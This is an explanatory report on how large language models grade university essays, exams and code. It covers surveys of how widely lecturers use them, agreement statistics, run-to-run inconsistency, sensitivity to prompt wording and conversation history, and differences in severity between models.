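# Bias, transparency and reproducibility problems when large language models grade university work

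## How language models grade university work, and how their marks are judged

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to instructions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all run on LLMs. Universities and individual lecturers have begun to use LLMs to mark essays, exams and code. An LLM grader is an LLM instructed to give a piece of student work a mark and, usually, a comment. *Advances in Auto-Grading with Large Language Models* (Frederick Eneye, Ijezue and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of LLM graders in fields from computer science and mathematics to the humanities.

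Marks decide who passes and what class of degree they get, so people ask the same questions about language models that they have long asked about human markers. They ask whether the same essay would get the same mark again, whether equally good work gets equal marks whoever wrote it, whether students can find out why they got a mark, and whether students still trust the result. Human marking is the natural comparison, but an awkward one because it is also inconsistent and sometimes biased.

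### From a submission to a mark

To have a 1,500-word psychology essay graded, a lecturer, or software acting for the lecturer, first assembles a prompt, which is everything the language model receives: the essay question, the rubric (the written criteria and mark levels), perhaps a model answer, and the student's text. Model answers help most with short questions and code, where some answers are simply correct. The prompt also specifies the form of the reply, for instance a number from 0 to 100 followed by a hundred words of comment.

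The model then writes its reply one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and zero makes it as little random as possible. The model generates the mark and the written justification, or rationale, in the same way. A mark of "62" appears because it was a likely continuation of the question, rubric and essay, and the procedure doesn't add up points unless the prompt demands a points scheme.

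*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three models on psychology assignments from three UK universities. The prompt first tells the model that it is an experienced examiner at the named university, then asks for a mark on the 0–100 scale. It can also include the rubric, either in full or cut down to a line per degree class. A First at Cambridge (70 and above), for example, means "excellent range and command of material, original critical analysis". The prompt can add the spread of earlier marks, which at Nottingham was about 9% Firsts, 50% upper seconds (60–69), 38% lower seconds (50–59) and 3% Thirds (40–49). It can also tell the model to judge each criterion separately, or to settle on a degree class before choosing a mark within it.

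The researchers set the temperature to zero and sent every assignment separately, so the model had no other student's essay to compare it with. A human marker, by contrast, has a sense of the range after reading forty scripts. The model returned a mark, a confidence figure and a probability for each mark that the university permits (between 60 and 69, only 62, 65 and 68 are allowed). It gave no rationale, because the researchers wanted only the numbers. A lecturer who pastes an essay into a chatbot has far less control and usually cannot set the temperature.

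Computers marked essays long before LLMs existed. In automated essay scoring, developers collect essays that people have already marked, measure features of each one, such as length, vocabulary and errors, and fit a formula that reproduces the human marks as closely as possible. Later systems replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks but still had to be trained on marked essays. An LLM can grade without any marked examples, which researchers call zero-shot grading. A lecturer with thirty scripts and no programming skills can therefore use one immediately, but nobody has fitted it to the standard of that course.

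The boundary between the two methods is not sharp. A lecturer can add marked examples to the prompt, or a developer can train the model further on local marks, and Corsi and colleagues regard both as a return to the older method with a newer model. They cite a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 came close to human agreement on short second-language essays only when it had such examples, and that it still fell short of a conventional trained scorer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study gives a reason to test current models for these differences but doesn't show how large they are now.

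### Who marks with language models

Using language models to grade is attractive because marking takes so much reading and writing. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) gives the example of a class of 50 students who each write 1,500 words and receive 200 words of feedback. The lecturer reads and writes a total of 85,000 words, about the length of a novel, for one assignment.

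Even so, lecturers use AI for marking much less than for other work. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) drew on 18,114 faculty responses among others, and put the share of faculty who use AI in teaching at 77%, up from 61% a year earlier. Generating feedback on student work came last of the seven uses it lists, apparently at 6%. UK figures are lower overall. In Jisc's *2024/5 UK higher education teaching staff digital experience insights survey findings*, 37% of 1,765 teaching staff had brought AI tools into their teaching, against 24% the year before. (Jisc is the UK's digital agency for universities and colleges.)

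In surveys with direct questions about marking, the share of educators who use AI for it differs by a factor of almost three. Watson and Rainie (2026) surveyed 1,057 US faculty members in autumn 2025 for *The AI Challenge*. Of these, 2% used generative AI a lot to grade student work, 9% used it a little and 88% did not use it for grading. More than two-thirds said it was cheating for a faculty member to grade essays this way. In Coursera's *AI in Higher Education* (2026), a survey of more than 4,200 students and educators in the UK, the US, India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, 30% of educators marked exams with AI and 30% marked other student work with it. FE News reports that 34% of UK educators mark exams with AI, apparently from the same survey.

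Much of that gap probably comes from who answered. In Coursera's sample, fewer than 5% of educators used AI rarely or never, whereas 26% of Watson and Rainie's respondents never used generative AI. Coursera, which sells AI courses and tools to universities, also asked about "AI" in general. Some of the 30% may therefore have meant the pattern-recognition software that, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, has helped to grade science and engineering classes for more than a decade. Watson and Rainie drew their American sample from faculty known to a national association of colleges and state that the results do not generalise. These surveys can't narrow the figure much beyond a tenth to a third of lecturers, and the lower end looks safer for the US.

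Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025 in which people with university email addresses did educators' work. About 7% concerned assessing students. In the category that covers evaluating students' performance and keeping their records, users handed the task over to the model in 48.9% of conversations instead of working through it jointly. Yet the 22 Northeastern University faculty members the company surveyed rated grading as the task AI did worst.

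Those numbers call for caution because the filter caught only about 1.5% of conversations from university addresses, the users were probably early adopters, and Anthropic could not tell how much the replies affected final marks. The public radio station WYSU (2025) noted that the company did not release the full data or say how many professors it covered, and that the period included the end of the academic year, when there is likely to be a lot of grading.

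UK staff describe more modest uses in Jisc's *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025). They use AI to mark answers that are simply right or wrong, draft feedback, or check work against the criteria, and some are trying it on whole assignments. Jisc has run a year-long pilot with colleges and universities, using general chatbots and tools built for education, such as Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. *Formative First* (2026), Jisc's account of the pilot, recommends beginning with formative work, which students do for feedback and practice. Many institutions remained cautious about summative work, where the mark counts towards a result.

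That caution may not stop AI grading from spreading. Copeland notes that companies selling learning platforms already advertise built-in AI grading, and The Chronicle of Higher Education expects use to grow as such tools arrive. Lecturers will then be able to grade with AI by pressing a button in software their university has already bought.

### What the agreement measures measure

Most studies of LLM graders have a model re-mark scripts that people have already marked, then compare the two sets of marks. The comparison relies mainly on three statistics.

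Correlation measures how closely two markers agree on which scripts are better. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1. The common Pearson version uses the marks themselves, while Spearman's version uses only their rank order. Neither measures whether one marker is harsher than the other.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the machine's mark and the reference mark, regardless of which is higher. It is measured in marks, so an MAE of 5 means that the machine's mark is off by five marks on average.

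Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily. Corsi and colleagues put all the marks in use in order and number their positions. For each script, they square the distance between the positions of the two markers' marks, so a gap of two positions counts four times as much as a gap of one. They add up these squares, then calculate the total expected if each marker's marks were dealt out at random among the scripts. To get QWK, they divide the observed total by the expected total and subtract the result from 1. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

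An extreme example shows how these can differ. Suppose five scripts are worth 45, 55, 62, 68 and 78. A constant marker gives every script 62, while a severe marker judges each script perfectly and then takes off ten marks.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Correlation | MAE | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mark | 45 | 55 | 62 | 68 | 78 | | | |
| Constant marker | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | undefined | 9.2 | 0 |
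| Severe marker | 35 | 45 | 52 | 58 | 68 | 1 | 10 | about 0.7 |

The constant marker, which gives all the work 62, misses by 17, 7, 0, 6 and 16 marks, a total of 46 and an average of 9.2. For QWK, 62 is the third of five positions, so the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. Shuffling the constant marker's marks at random changes nothing because they are all the same, so the chance total is also 10 and QWK is 1 − 10/10 = 0. Correlation is undefined because the constant marker's marks do not vary.

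The constant marker does better than the severe marker on MAE, 9.2 against 10. This ranking is absurd, because adding ten to each of the severe marker's marks would make them all correct, while no adjustment could fix the constant marker's, which are all 62. Measuring severity (the general tendency to mark low or high) would not expose the problem either, because the constant marker's errors nearly cancel out, leaving its marks only 0.4 too high on average.

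When students' marks bunch together, as they do in British universities, any marker who stays close to the average will have a low MAE. The Nottingham assignments in the study by Corsi and colleagues had a mean of 62.6 and a standard deviation of 6.8. If those marks followed a bell curve, somebody who gave every script 62 without reading it would be off by only about five marks on average. An MAE of five from an LLM grader on a class like this is therefore poor evidence that the grader can tell good work from bad.

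QWK falls when two markers spread their marks differently, even if they rank every script in the same order. Some researchers therefore also report a normalised version, which divides QWK by the highest value possible with those two spreads. QWK has no natural threshold for "good" agreement. For scale, Mizumoto and Eguchi reported in 2023 that a GPT model working zero-shot reached 0.39 on a set of English-language test essays, and 0.62 once they added measurements of the language in each essay.

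### Four properties that come apart

The constant marker, which gives every script 62, is perfectly repeatable because the same script gets the same mark each time it is graded with nothing changed. Repeatability is the narrow case of reproducibility, which is whether the same work gets the same mark again under the same or changed conditions. Changing the prompt or the model would be a harder test, but the constant marker would also pass it because it ignores its input.

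Agreement with other markers is a separate measure, on which the constant marker's QWK is zero. Agreement is also only indirect evidence of validity, which is whether a mark reflects what the assessment is meant to measure. A machine that only counted words would agree fairly well with human markers wherever better students wrote more. Critics of essay scoring raised this worry well before LLMs, and the research that Corsi and colleagues review had established that automated systems could match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary instead of the qualities being assessed.

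Group bias is a systematic difference in marks between groups of students whose work is of equal quality. Marks can be free of group bias and still be unfair to individual students. A marker that gives every script 62 has no group bias, but its mark is too low for a script worth 78 and too high for one worth 45.

In practice, high overall agreement with bias against a group is more worrying than low agreement without bias. A grader could match the reference marks exactly, except that it takes five marks from every student in a group that makes up 5% of the class. The mean absolute error (MAE) over the whole class would be only a quarter of a mark. Any summary of agreement would look very good, and nobody would see the harm until they compared the groups. If the human marks had the same bias, the MAE would be zero because the grader would reproduce them exactly.

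### How well human markers agree

Two lecturers who mark the same scripts give different marks. Dracup (1997) found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 across the compulsory units of a UK psychology degree. Correlations were lower for optional units, and some were not statistically significant. Laming (1990) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 between pairs of examiners who marked university exam answers blind. Corsi and colleagues report that reviews of the wider literature contain coefficients across almost the full possible range, depending on the task, the discipline and the number of students.

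Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of marks have in common. That share is about 86% at the top of Dracup's range (0.93) and about 22% at the bottom (0.47). Markers disagree partly because they read and apply the same criteria differently, which Bloxham and colleagues (2016) found even among experienced assessors in one department.

When a language model assesses the same work twice, the like-for-like comparison is with one lecturer marking it twice without remembering the first attempt. Several institutions in the Jisc pilot noticed that the same piece of work got slightly different output on different runs, and Jisc replied that different educators can also reach different judgements. They can, but that concerns agreement between two people rather than the consistency of a single marker.

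Disagreement between human markers also limits what researchers can learn by comparing a machine's marks with one person's. Suppose that each human mark is the script's true quality plus some random error, and that two markers are equally error-prone and err independently. If their marks correlate at 0.47, a perfect grader, which always returned the true quality, would correlate with either marker at only about 0.69, the square root of 0.47. If they correlate at 0.93, the limit rises to 0.96. An LLM grader that correlates at 0.60 with a lecturer's marks might therefore correlate with true quality at about 0.88 in the first case or about 0.62 in the second, and researchers can't tell which applies without a second human marker.

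Lecturers and language models can make the same errors. If both give too much credit for length, the shared error raises the correlation between their marks and makes the model look like a better grader than it is.

Corsi and colleagues had only one mark for each assignment, the final mark after the university's own checks, so they took their human benchmark from the older studies. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate noise in the human marks from real divergence by the machine. Borrowed benchmarks are also hard to compare with new results, because a correlation depends on how widely the students differ. Two markers' scores will correlate better on a class that runs from fail to First than on one where nearly everybody deserves an upper second, even if the markers are equally careful with both. A fairer test is to have at least two people mark the same scripts independently, then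 compare the machine's marks with each person's and the people's marks with each other.

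## Whether the same work gets the same mark twice

A lecturer who gives the same model the same essay and prompt on two consecutive days may get a mark of 66 on the first and 69 on the second by chance. A perfectly repeatable grader would give the same mark both times, but it could still grade badly, for example by giving every essay 62.

### Chance in the choice of words

A model assigns a score z to each possible next fragment of text. The software divides each score by the temperature T and gives the fragment a probability proportional to e^(z/T). The model then picks the next fragment using these probabilities.

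Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "62" a probability of 60%, "65" 30% and "68" 10%. Halving the temperature doubles the model's raw score for each mark, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, giving 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of "62" rises to 94%, and at zero the model always writes "62". The same essay would therefore get a mark other than 62 in four runs out of ten at a temperature of 1, but in about one run in 17 at 0.25.

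If the prompt asks for a comment before the mark, random word choices in the comment can affect the mark, because the model bases the mark on the text before it. A comment that happens to begin "The argument is clear but" can lead to a lower mark than one that begins "The argument is clear and". Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they reply, so they can make hundreds of these random choices before giving a mark.

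Some of these models don't let users set the temperature to zero, which is the obvious way to make marks more consistent. A developer's post in OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes the error message for any value other than the default of 1. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) reports that users of the newer GPT-5.4 can change the temperature only if they switch reasoning off, and that Google advises against changing it for Gemini 3. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting for that model, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* announces the same for Claude 5 Sonnet. Without an error message, a lecturer who asks for zero may wrongly believe that the marks no longer depend on chance.

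### What still varies at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next token. Identical requests still often produce different replies because of rounding in the model's calculations.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Language models use more digits than this, but they do a very large number of additions for every fragment of text, and small discrepancies remain.

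The order of addition changes because companies process many users' requests together in batches, and the processors split up a long sum differently for a large batch than for a small one. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting differences spread through the layers of the model and from one fragment of text to the next. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so the same essay may be processed with slightly different arithmetic at different times of day.

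Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, finds that results vary because the batch varies. The same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time. The paper rejects the common explanation that parallel hardware adds numbers in whatever order its processor cores happen to finish. The company asked a large Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Once the engineers had made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 texts were the same.

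A difference in the last digit can change the output only when two candidates are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. If 68 and 70 are almost equally probable marks for an essay, it could therefore get either, but an essay for which 62 is far more probable than any other mark will keep getting 62. A reply that is only a number has very few places where such a tie can occur, while a long comment written before the mark has hundreds.

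Mixture-of-experts models have a further weak point. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each fragment of text and uses only the top few. A tiny change in the scores can change which experts do the calculation. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that small, meaningless noise is enough to alter the router's choices. In *Variational Routing* (2026), researchers added slight noise to the input of a Qwen model, and the overlap between the experts chosen with and without the noise fell to 0.53, where 1 means identical choices. The noise was artificial, so the figure doesn't measure how often rounding on a real server changes a mark.

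Fixing the order of the arithmetic slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the order fixed. Developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A university that runs an open model on its own machines could accept that delay, but a lecturer with a chatbot subscription normally can't choose to fix the order.

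### How often the marks change

Researchers who have had a model mark the same work more than once report anything from near-perfect consistency to almost none. They tested different models on different work, and some of the disagreement comes from their choice of statistics.

In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) used an LLM grader in a machine-learning course at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. Students in the course hand in notebooks, which combine code, its output, charts and written analysis. The researchers graded 23 students' submissions for one homework five times with each of four OpenAI models.

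| Model | Temperature | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest gap for any student |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0 | 65.2% | 1 point |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 47.8% | 3 points |
| gpt-5 | 1 | 13.0% | 5 points |
| gpt-5-mini | 1 | 13.0% | 6.5 points |

With gpt-5, only three of the 23 students got the same total each time. Hajizada and colleagues attribute the difference to temperature, and advise against grading with models that cannot run at a low temperature unless staff add stability checks and review the marks. They also cite a 2024 study by Chiang and colleagues of a course with more than 1,000 students, in which students compared LLM marking to "spinning a slot machine".

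Temperature is a plausible explanation, but the gpt-4.1 and gpt-5 models also differ in other ways, and this experiment can't isolate the effect of temperature. Counting unchanged totals also makes the instability look dramatic, because the homework has 26 questions and a total stays the same only if every question's mark does (or if the changes cancel out). If each question independently had a 98% chance of keeping its mark through all five runs, about 59% of totals would stay the same. At 92% per question, only 11% would. A drop of six percentage points per question could therefore produce roughly the gap between gpt-4.1 and gpt-5. It is also unclear how much five points matter, because Hajizada and colleagues don't give the maximum mark for this homework.

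*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested temperature more cleanly by changing only that setting within each of 11 models. The models marked practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Using a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the model; the 100% was for a model whose marks did not vary at all at zero. For the mid-priced and expensive models the share was 44–61%, so about half of the variance had other causes, presumably the arithmetic. At 0.7, the variance across all 11 models corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43 points between runs on the same essay, or roughly four marks out of 100.

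A high temperature does not always produce unstable marks. Frohn, who works at Khan Academy, had models judge 900 short conversations in which high-school students explained their maths to an AI assistant. For each criterion, the model answered only whether the student had met it. Even at a temperature of 1, each model's repeated answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 to 0.97. This statistic measures agreement among several markers, corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The conversations averaged around 20 words and the answer was yes or no. In most cases one answer was probably far more likely than the other, so random sampling rarely changed the result.

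*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) reports the least consistent marking of university essays. Claude 3.5, DeepSeek v2, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 24B each marked 67 Italian essays from a master's course in psychology three times. The paper calls these runs "prompt replications", and all three used an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.25. It measures stability with Kendall's W, which compares the order in which the runs rank the essays and reaches 1 when the order is always the same. For total marks, W ranged from 0.13 to 0.42, and for some single criteria it was 0.00.

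Yet the average marks hardly changed between runs. Claude's totals, out of 30, averaged 2.84, 2.82 and 2.75 points above the human marks in the three runs. The two findings are compatible because the marks were so close together. Averaged over the runs, all 67 of Claude's totals lay between 28 and 30, so a change of one point could move an essay past dozens of others. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 each averaged 6.00 out of 6 for pertinence, one of the four criteria. Practically every essay got full marks in every run, so the marks were highly repeatable, but W was 0.00 because there was no ranking to reproduce.

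Kendall's W is also hard to interpret with only three runs. Three unrelated rankings give a value of about a third, not zero, so the lowest values would literally mean that the runs ranked the essays in partly opposite orders. Tied marks are a more likely cause, since they lower W unless the calculation corrects for them. The results therefore suggest that these models, all since superseded, barely distinguished between the essays, and are only weak evidence that a student's mark would vary widely from one run to the next.

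The closest test of recent models used research papers written by AI systems, not student work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 judge 52 such papers four times each against detailed rubrics. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

On individual rubric questions, however, Claude was more consistent, giving the same answer in all four runs on 93–95% of questions, compared with 88–90% for GPT-6 Astra. A paper met a condition only if it passed every question under it, so one changed answer could change the grade, and Claude's changed answers seem to have decided the result more often. The same could happen in a university course where failing one essential criterion fails the whole assignment. If the marking scheme adds up points instead, one changed answer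 usually has little effect on the total.

None of these researchers had a person mark the same work twice, so their results don't allow a fair comparison with a human marker's consistency. Agreement among Frohn's three trained raters ranged from 0.66 to 0.91, mostly lower than the agreement between repeated marks from the same model, but this measures agreement between different people rather than one person's consistency.

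### One mark below a First

Small variations matter most near a grade boundary. Suppose a First begins at 70 and a script's machine marks average 69 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 1. If the marks follow a bell curve, a single run will give the script a First about 16% of the time. With the same spread, a script that averages 71 will miss a First about 16% of the time, and one that averages 65 will almost never get one.

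Averaging several runs reduces the random variation in the mark. The standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging four runs cuts it from 1 mark to 0.5. The boundary of 70 is then two standard deviations above 69, and a script that averages 69 reaches it only about 2% of the time. If the university rounds 69.5 up to 70, the script reaches the boundary about 31% of the time with one run and 16% with four.

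Averaging four runs helps less when the marks vary more. With a standard deviation of four marks, close to what Sunkavalli's figures imply at a temperature of 0.7, the same script would reach 70 in about 40% of single runs and 31% of four-run averages. The lecturer also has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because somebody who grades the script up to five times and stops at the first 70 has a 58% chance of giving it a First, even with a standard deviation of one mark.

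Grading the same work several times costs little. Hajizada and colleagues paid about $2.41 to grade the class once with gpt-4.1 and $12.07 to grade it five times. They estimate that the work takes an instructor ten hours. Repeated runs can also show which marks are doubtful enough for a person to check, and Korthals and colleagues use them this way in their SURE framework.

### Averaging does not correct a wrong mark

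Suppose the script averaging 69 is worth 74. One run gives it the First it deserves 16% of the time, but the average of four runs does so only 2% of the time. Averaging makes this student more likely to get the wrong class of mark because it reduces the variation between runs but not the five-mark error common to all of them.

Frohn tested this directly, with majority votes instead of averages. Seven votes were not significantly more accurate than one, measured against the majority verdict of three human raters. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches between two markers that would occur by chance. For GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.701 with one vote to 0.714 with seven. The votes were so alike that the majority nearly always matched the first vote, whether that vote was right or wrong. Frohn also cites a 2026 study by Xue and colleagues of five older models, in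 which five votes improved quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) by less than 1%.

By a rough estimate, chance contributes little to the total error in Sunkavalli's essay marks. After averaging three runs, the two most accurate models still had a root-mean-square error of about 165 points out of 1,000. (This measure resembles the MAE but gives large misses more weight.) If these models varied between runs as much as the panel did on average, averaging an unlimited number of runs would have reduced the error only to about 163. Errors in the human marks account for some of the remainder.

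Lowering the temperature may make marks less accurate. When Frohn compared single runs, GPT-5.4 Nano's agreement with the human verdict was 0.564 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. GPT-5.4 Mini also did better at 1, while the full GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. A lecturer who picks the setting with the steadiest marks, without comparing them with human ones, could therefore get less accurate marks.

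## How marks change with the instructions, the model and its version

Lecturers rewrite their prompts from year to year, and companies replace their models more often. Either change can raise or lower the marks of a whole class, whereas random variation between identical runs raises some students' marks and lowers others'.

### A strict preamble

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested the effect of instructions at KAUST, a science and technology university in Saudi Arabia. They used a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and a machine learning exam taken by 1,038. Students had to write code in both, and two people had independently marked each student's exam. The prompt contained the question, the rubric, a breakdown of the points, a reference solution, the student's code and a role for the model, by default "a strict but fair teaching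 assistant".

On the computer vision exam, the two human markers differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, ranging from 0.85 for the closest of the ten pairs of markers to 3.55 for the furthest apart. The best of 171 combinations of model and prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with the default wording, differed from the average of the two human marks by an average of 1.64 points.

Comparing 1.64 with 2.61 favours the model, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. If both people make independent errors of the same typical size, a perfect grader would have an MAE of about 1.3 against that average, half of 2.61, and a third equally careful person would have an MAE of about 2.3. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also compared each model with each person separately. Gemini 3 Flash differed from a single person's mark by about 2.1 points on average, still less than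 the two people differed from each other. GPT-5.5 did about as well as a human marker on this test, and Claude Opus 5 did worse.

The researchers then replaced the default description with a harsher one. They described the model as a "HARSH teaching assistant" and instructed it to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" for incomplete or faulty work and, finally, to "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." A lecturer who thought last year's marks were too generous might well write something similar.

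Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, were badly affected. Of the 17 tested, 14 now had an MAE of at least 8 points out of 35, and larger models did not reliably do better. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave practically every student zero, and GLM-4-9B came close.

The commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept grading, and Habibullah and colleagues describe the effect on them as a shift in calibration. The shift was still large enough that students would have noticed it. GPT-5.5's average mark fell by 2.6 points out of 35, which is more than seven marks out of 100. Claude Opus 5's average fell by the equivalent of about five marks out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by nearly four.

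### The sentences that withhold credit

The researchers gave three of the open models different parts of the preamble to find out which words made the marking worse. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE) in marks out of 35, where an MAE of 26 means that almost everyone got zero.

| Model | Default wording | "HARSH" alone | With "minimum score" | With "no partial credit" | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
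| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The word "harsh" had little effect by itself. Replacing it with "fair" did not help when the other two sentences stayed in the prompt, and Mistral-Small-24B still had an MAE of 25.05. Prompts that asked for a rigorous or exacting marker, but did not order it to withhold credit, each pushed only two of 13 models past the 8-point threshold.

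The researchers leave the cause open. One plausible explanation is that the instruction contradicts the rubric, which requires partial credit. Some replies fit this well. Both human markers gave one student full marks, 12 out of 12, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote that the student had completed most tasks correctly, listed ten points' worth of credit, and gave a mark of zero. However, removing the breakdown of points from the prompt made the marks worse for all five models tested, when it should have improved them if the contradiction were the cause.

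On the machine learning exam, the same preamble made ten of the 17 open models less accurate and seven more accurate. With the default wording, 15 of the 17 had marked this exam too generously, so the harsher instruction cancelled part of that error. An instruction to be lenient had equally unpredictable effects. It cut GPT-5.4's MAE from 4.69 to 2.69 on the computer vision exam, where the model had been too harsh, and raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the machine learning exam, which has about 65 points. A lecturer who adjusts the wording until the model's marks match those given on last year's exam could therefore make this year's marks less accurate.

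Across the 17 open models, accuracy on one exam was also practically uncorrelated with accuracy on the other (−0.07). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the least accurate on computer vision, tied for the most accurate on machine learning. Both exams came from the same university and asked for code, so there is little reason to expect a model's accuracy in another department to be a better guide.

### Repair by further training

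Changing the prompt did not fully solve the problem. Habibullah and colleagues tried sending each line of the rubric as a separate request, which helped only one of four models. They also had each model grade with both the strict and the default wording and then reconcile the two results. This brought the marks back to roughly the level produced by the default wording alone, at three times the cost.

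Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, worked much better. The researchers used five small open models and about 3,900 answers from the two exams, each paired with the average of its two human marks. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a light method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. They then tested the models on the work of 322 students, which they had kept out of the training.

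Training reduced the five models' average mean absolute error (MAE) from 5.54 to 1.87 points on the computer vision exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the machine learning exam. The human markers of these students differed by 2.83 points on the first exam and 5.19 on the second. Before training, the harsh preamble added as much as 20 points to a model's MAE. After training, it and two milder versions added at most 0.32. Models trained on only one exam also improved on the other, but by less.

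Few courses have hundreds of scripts that two people have marked independently. A model trained on local marks will also pick up any habits that the local markers share.

### Earlier work in the same conversation

When a lecturer pastes one essay after another into the same chat, the model receives the earlier essays and its earlier marks along with the new one, so the prompt changes each time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested the effect of this at City University of Hong Kong with 50 reports by graduate students of software engineering. Grok-4.1-Fast graded each report in a fresh conversation. It also graded all 50 in one conversation, in alphabetical order of file name and then in reverse. The researchers set the temperature to zero, ran each arrangement three times and averaged the results.

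Grading in a continuing conversation changed the grades significantly and also changed which students did better than others. The researchers measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks keep all the students in the same relative positions. The correlation with marks from fresh conversations was 0.374 for alphabetical order and 0.511 for reverse order. The correlation between the two orders was only 0.532, so a student's relative position depended partly on the file name. For comparison, single runs in fresh conversations had correlations of 0.67 or higher with each other on the full set of 180 reports.

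Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the history moves the model away from the human standard, but their evidence is thin. Of the reports that teaching assistants had given a B or lower, the model placed 42% in its bottom fifth when it graded them in fresh conversations, 33% when it graded them in alphabetical order and 25% in reverse order. These percentages suggest that there were only 12 such reports, so the results would differ by only one or two reports.

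Marks can also change when a model grades many answers in one prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, put 2,000 items per task into random batches of 25, then shuffled them into new batches. With five small open models, 11–22% of decisions changed on two tasks, grading short answers and spotting harmful comments. With four somewhat larger models, the range was 6–15%. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, altered far fewer decisions.

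In one example, students were asked how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance, and one correctly answered that the optimum lies within the range. The model marked this answer correct when grading it alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third, with a probability of at least 0.85 each time. Batch grading helped some students and hurt others, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and a lecturer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

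Mixing strong and weak work may limit the drift. *AMEL* (2026), a test of three small models, found no significant drift across a conversation when the items came in a balanced order. But a lecturer can't arrange scripts that way before knowing how good they are. It is simpler to start a new conversation for every script. This need not cost much more, because many services can store and reuse the part of the prompt that all requests share.

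### Twelve models on the same essays

Sunkavalli's audit shows how much marks depend on the model when the prompt stays the same. It covers 977 of the Brazilian practice essays and 1,400 English-language school essays. The 12 models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Eleven of them graded every essay three times, and the other did the same for only the Brazilian essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, which means writing down the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. This prevents a researcher from choosing the tests after seeing the results.

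On the Brazilian essays, which were marked from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human mark and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. Switching from Llama to Claude would lower the class average by 219 points, or 22 marks out of 100. Yet their correlations with the human marks were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and those of all 12 models lay between 0.47 and 0.56. A university that chose its model by correlation would not see the difference in severity.

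The human marks came from online correction services that did not document who the markers were, so it is uncertain how harsh any one model is in absolute terms. This uncertainty does not affect the 219-point gap between the models.

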